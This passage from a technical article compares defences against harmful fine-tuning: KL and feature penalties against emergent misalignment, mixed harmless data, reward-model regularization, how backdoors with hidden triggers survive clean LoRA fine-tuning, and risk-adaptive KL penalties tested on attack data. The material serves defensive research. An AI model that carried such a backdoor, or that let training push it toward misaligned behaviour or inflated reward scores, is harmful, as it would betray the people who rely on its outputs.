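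p = (d + λp₀)/(1 + λ).

The penalty therefore acts like training on a blend of the new answers and the original model's own answers. At λ = 0.1, the new data gets about 91% of the weight, so the model should eventually learn the redefined operators. If the two distributions in the KL formula were swapped, a new answer that had a probability of 0.1% under the original model would reach about 97% at the same λ. At λ = 1, half of the new behaviour should survive, but in the experiment harmful medical answers fell from 51.7% to 0.8%.

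The KL penalty was probably much stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests, which could happen if the training code summed the divergence over all tokens but averaged the ordinary loss. Slow learning may also have contributed to the arithmetic result, since even ordinary training had learned the task only partly. The result therefore doesn't establish that a KL penalty must block unusual tasks. A sweep of λ on the arithmetic task would show whether a weaker penalty allows learning there while still limiting misalignment.

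Another weakness is that misalignment becomes general again after a small amount of further training without the penalty, according to Soligo and colleagues (as reported by Kaczér and colleagues). A provider would therefore have to keep the penalty on in every later round of fine-tuning.

#### Was LDIFS too weak?

A sweep in the paper's appendix suggests that the LDIFS result is not strong evidence against representation penalties. Kaczér and colleagues varied the LDIFS penalty's strength from 0.01 to 1.0. On the medical data, general misalignment stayed between 20.2% and 21.7%, and narrow harm between 51.3% and 53.3%, with no clear trend in either. LDIFS was also close to ordinary fine-tuning on the arithmetic and Faroese tasks.

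A strong enough feature penalty must slow learning, because in the limit it keeps the penalized representations fixed. If a hundredfold increase in the penalty's weight, λ, changes neither harmful behaviour nor ordinary learning, this indicates that the penalty had little effect. That is slightly odd, because the published formula sums squared differences over thousands of coordinates at every token, so even a small λ should have a noticeable effect. Perhaps the code averaged the differences instead.

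So the experiment doesn't show whether penalizing changes in features prevents emergent misalignment. Testing this would require raising λ until the model began to learn the narrow task less well, then comparing LDIFS with the KL penalty at settings where the model learns the task equally well with either.

#### Persona vectors and mixed data

Persona vectors work by adding the evil direction during training, so the weights don't need to move towards it to fit the harmful data. The training program removes the addition once training ends. One result from Drake and Eberstadt fits this account. When they steered a model away from the harmful direction while training it on bad medical advice, general misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. The rise appeared with three random seeds, and steering in random directions did not produce it. The weights had presumably learned to compensate for the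 steering, and still did so once the steering was removed.

The method raised accuracy on Faroese from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs, for reasons that remain unclear, but it greatly reduced accuracy in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on school mathematics raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 66% to 91%, while adding the evil vector at the strength used above left it at 38%. The model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and steering probably made those answers worse. The KL penalty lowered the result only to 88%, and mixed data did not lower it. These reinforcement-learning figures are averages over three runs.

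Mixed data needs no penalty at all. For the selected version, Kaczér and colleagues scored each harmless example by how much worse several misaligned models predicted its answer than the aligned model did:

score = (average misaligned loss − aligned loss)/aligned loss.

The defence added the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals, which had tended to make the models incoherent. The misaligned models were trained on subjects other than the one under test, so the defence did not depend on access to the customer's data.

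Kaczér and colleagues recommend this method, but the evidence for selecting examples rather than drawing them at random is weaker on the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% extra data, general misalignment averaged 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones, compared with 30.3% without a defence. Random examples did slightly better on the legal and security data. With 50% extra data, selection had a clearer advantage, with misalignment at 0.3% compared with 1.0% for random examples.

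On the 32B model, adding 20% harmless answers, written by the original model, to the medical training data reduced general misalignment from 35.4% to 2.3%. Harmful medical answers fell only from 64.3% to 62.0%, and 0.4% of general answers were incoherent. Adding these answers is similar to using an output penalty with general questions as the reference inputs. In the invented two-weight model, this kind of penalty finds the narrow update.

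### Reward models

A reward model is a language model that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other language models. Its scores need to be accurate on prompts and answers unlike those in its own training data, because training pushes the other model towards whatever scores highly. If the scores are wrong on unfamiliar answers, training can raise the score while making the answers worse.

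Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If r is the score, y₊ the preferred answer to a prompt x, and y₋ the rejected one, the usual loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The score comes from a new, randomly initialized output layer, which is the situation in which Kumar and colleagues predict feature distortion.

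Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* by keeping the original text-generating output layer alongside the new one. Both layers read the same internal representations. Training minimizes (1 − α) times the reward loss plus α times a text-generation loss. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the preferred answer. Unlike LDIFS, this method allows the representations to change as long as they remain useful for producing text.

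The table shows how often a model with 2 billion weights picked the preferred answer after training on 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection. The other two are accuracies on separate collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Method | 400,000 pairs (%) | 40,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 63.8 / 66.4 / 69.5 | 63.9 / 68.6 / 68.2 |
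| Ordinary training | 72.1 / 73.4 / 71.2 | 68.8 / 70.3 / 69.1 |
| Required margin between scores | 72.0 / 75.0 / 72.6 | 69.6 / 69.8 / 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 72.1 / 71.2 | 68.5 / 68.8 / 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three models | 72.8 / 76.8 / 73.7 | 69.9 / 72.2 / 71.1 |
| Text-generation loss | 73.2 / 79.8 / 73.4 | 71.5 / 78.7 / 73.0 |

The text-generation loss improved all three scores, especially with less data. An ensemble was marginally better on MT-Bench with the larger dataset, but it requires training three models. Freezing the pretrained features gave the worst results nearly everywhere, so they needed to change for this task. The loss seems to have allowed useful changes while preventing some harmful ones.

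The gain may not come only from preserving old features. The extra loss trains the model to write the preferred answers, so it also gives the model more training on human preferences. Applying the loss to unrelated text would separate the two effects. The results are from 2024 and a small model, so they are weak evidence about current reward models.

### When retention is the harm

Keeping the original behaviour is a mistake if that behaviour is dangerous. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor during training, which is a hidden association between a particular trigger in the input and an answer the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on clean data would want this to erase the backdoor.

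Fine-tuning with LoRA on clean data rarely removes a backdoor from a language model. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned three backdoored models on clean classification data, using two kinds of backdoor and three tasks. After LoRA, the backdoor still worked at least 84% of the time in all 18 combinations. Full fine-tuning is not reliable either. It reduced the backdoor's success rate below 50% in eight combinations, but left it almost unchanged in every combination where the task was judging grammar.

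Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main cause. LoRA's updates were much smaller than the leading directions of the pretrained weights, and they pointed only weakly in directions useful for the clean task. In most cases the compromised model had also scored between 75% and 86% on the clean task before any fine-tuning, so it needed little change to perform the task. Their modified version of LoRA trains the update to capture more of the clean task, keeps it away from the main directions of the original weights and enlarges it after training. This version removed most of the backdoors with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

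LoRA usually leaves the backdoor working for the same reason that it protects useful abilities. PiSSA, which forgot the most in Li, Lu and Liu's comparison of adapters, weakened the backdoor more than plain LoRA in several cases, but usually didn't remove it either. A penalty that pulls a model towards θ0 should have the same drawback, because θ0 contains the backdoor.

### A penalty that varies with risk

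The penalties so far treat every training example alike, so a strength that blocks harmful data also slows harmless learning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead vary the strength of a KL penalty during training. A separate program estimates a risk s between 0 and 1 for each batch, and the loss becomes

(1 − β)·(ordinary loss) + β·(KL penalty), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)·s.

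If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, for instance, a batch with a risk of 0.25 gets a β of 0.3. The risk estimate comes either from another language model that grades answers, or from a simple linear classifier that reads the original model's activations before it writes anything. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one.)

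Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights on three kinds of attack data and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Fixed constraint (%) | Adaptive penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful answers | 96.9 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 examples of total obedience | 17.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Refusals mixed with a backdoor, trigger present | 92.5 | 38.4 | 10.4 |

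(The figures are averages over the models. The last row leaves out Phi-3.5-mini, which hardly learned the backdoor under ordinary fine-tuning.)

On purely harmful data, a fixed constraint gave nearly all the benefit. This makes sense because an adaptive penalty is almost fixed when every batch is risky. Adapting the penalty's strength had a much larger effect on the backdoor data, where harmful examples were mixed with good ones.

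The penalty also preserved flaws in the original models. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18.9% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data, half of which was refusals, cut this to 2.7%, but fine-tuning with the adaptive penalty cut it only to 12.7%. The requests were harmful even when the training answers were refusals, so the penalty probably limited how much the model learned to refuse.

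Emergent misalignment would be a harder test for this approach. The requests in the insecure-code and bad-advice datasets are innocent, and the people who built the datasets filtered out obviously harmful answers. A classifier that reads only the request would be unlikely to raise the penalty on such data, and a model that grades answers might also miss the flaws. Mixing in ordinary answers from the original model avoids this problem because it doesn't require identifying the dangerous training examples.
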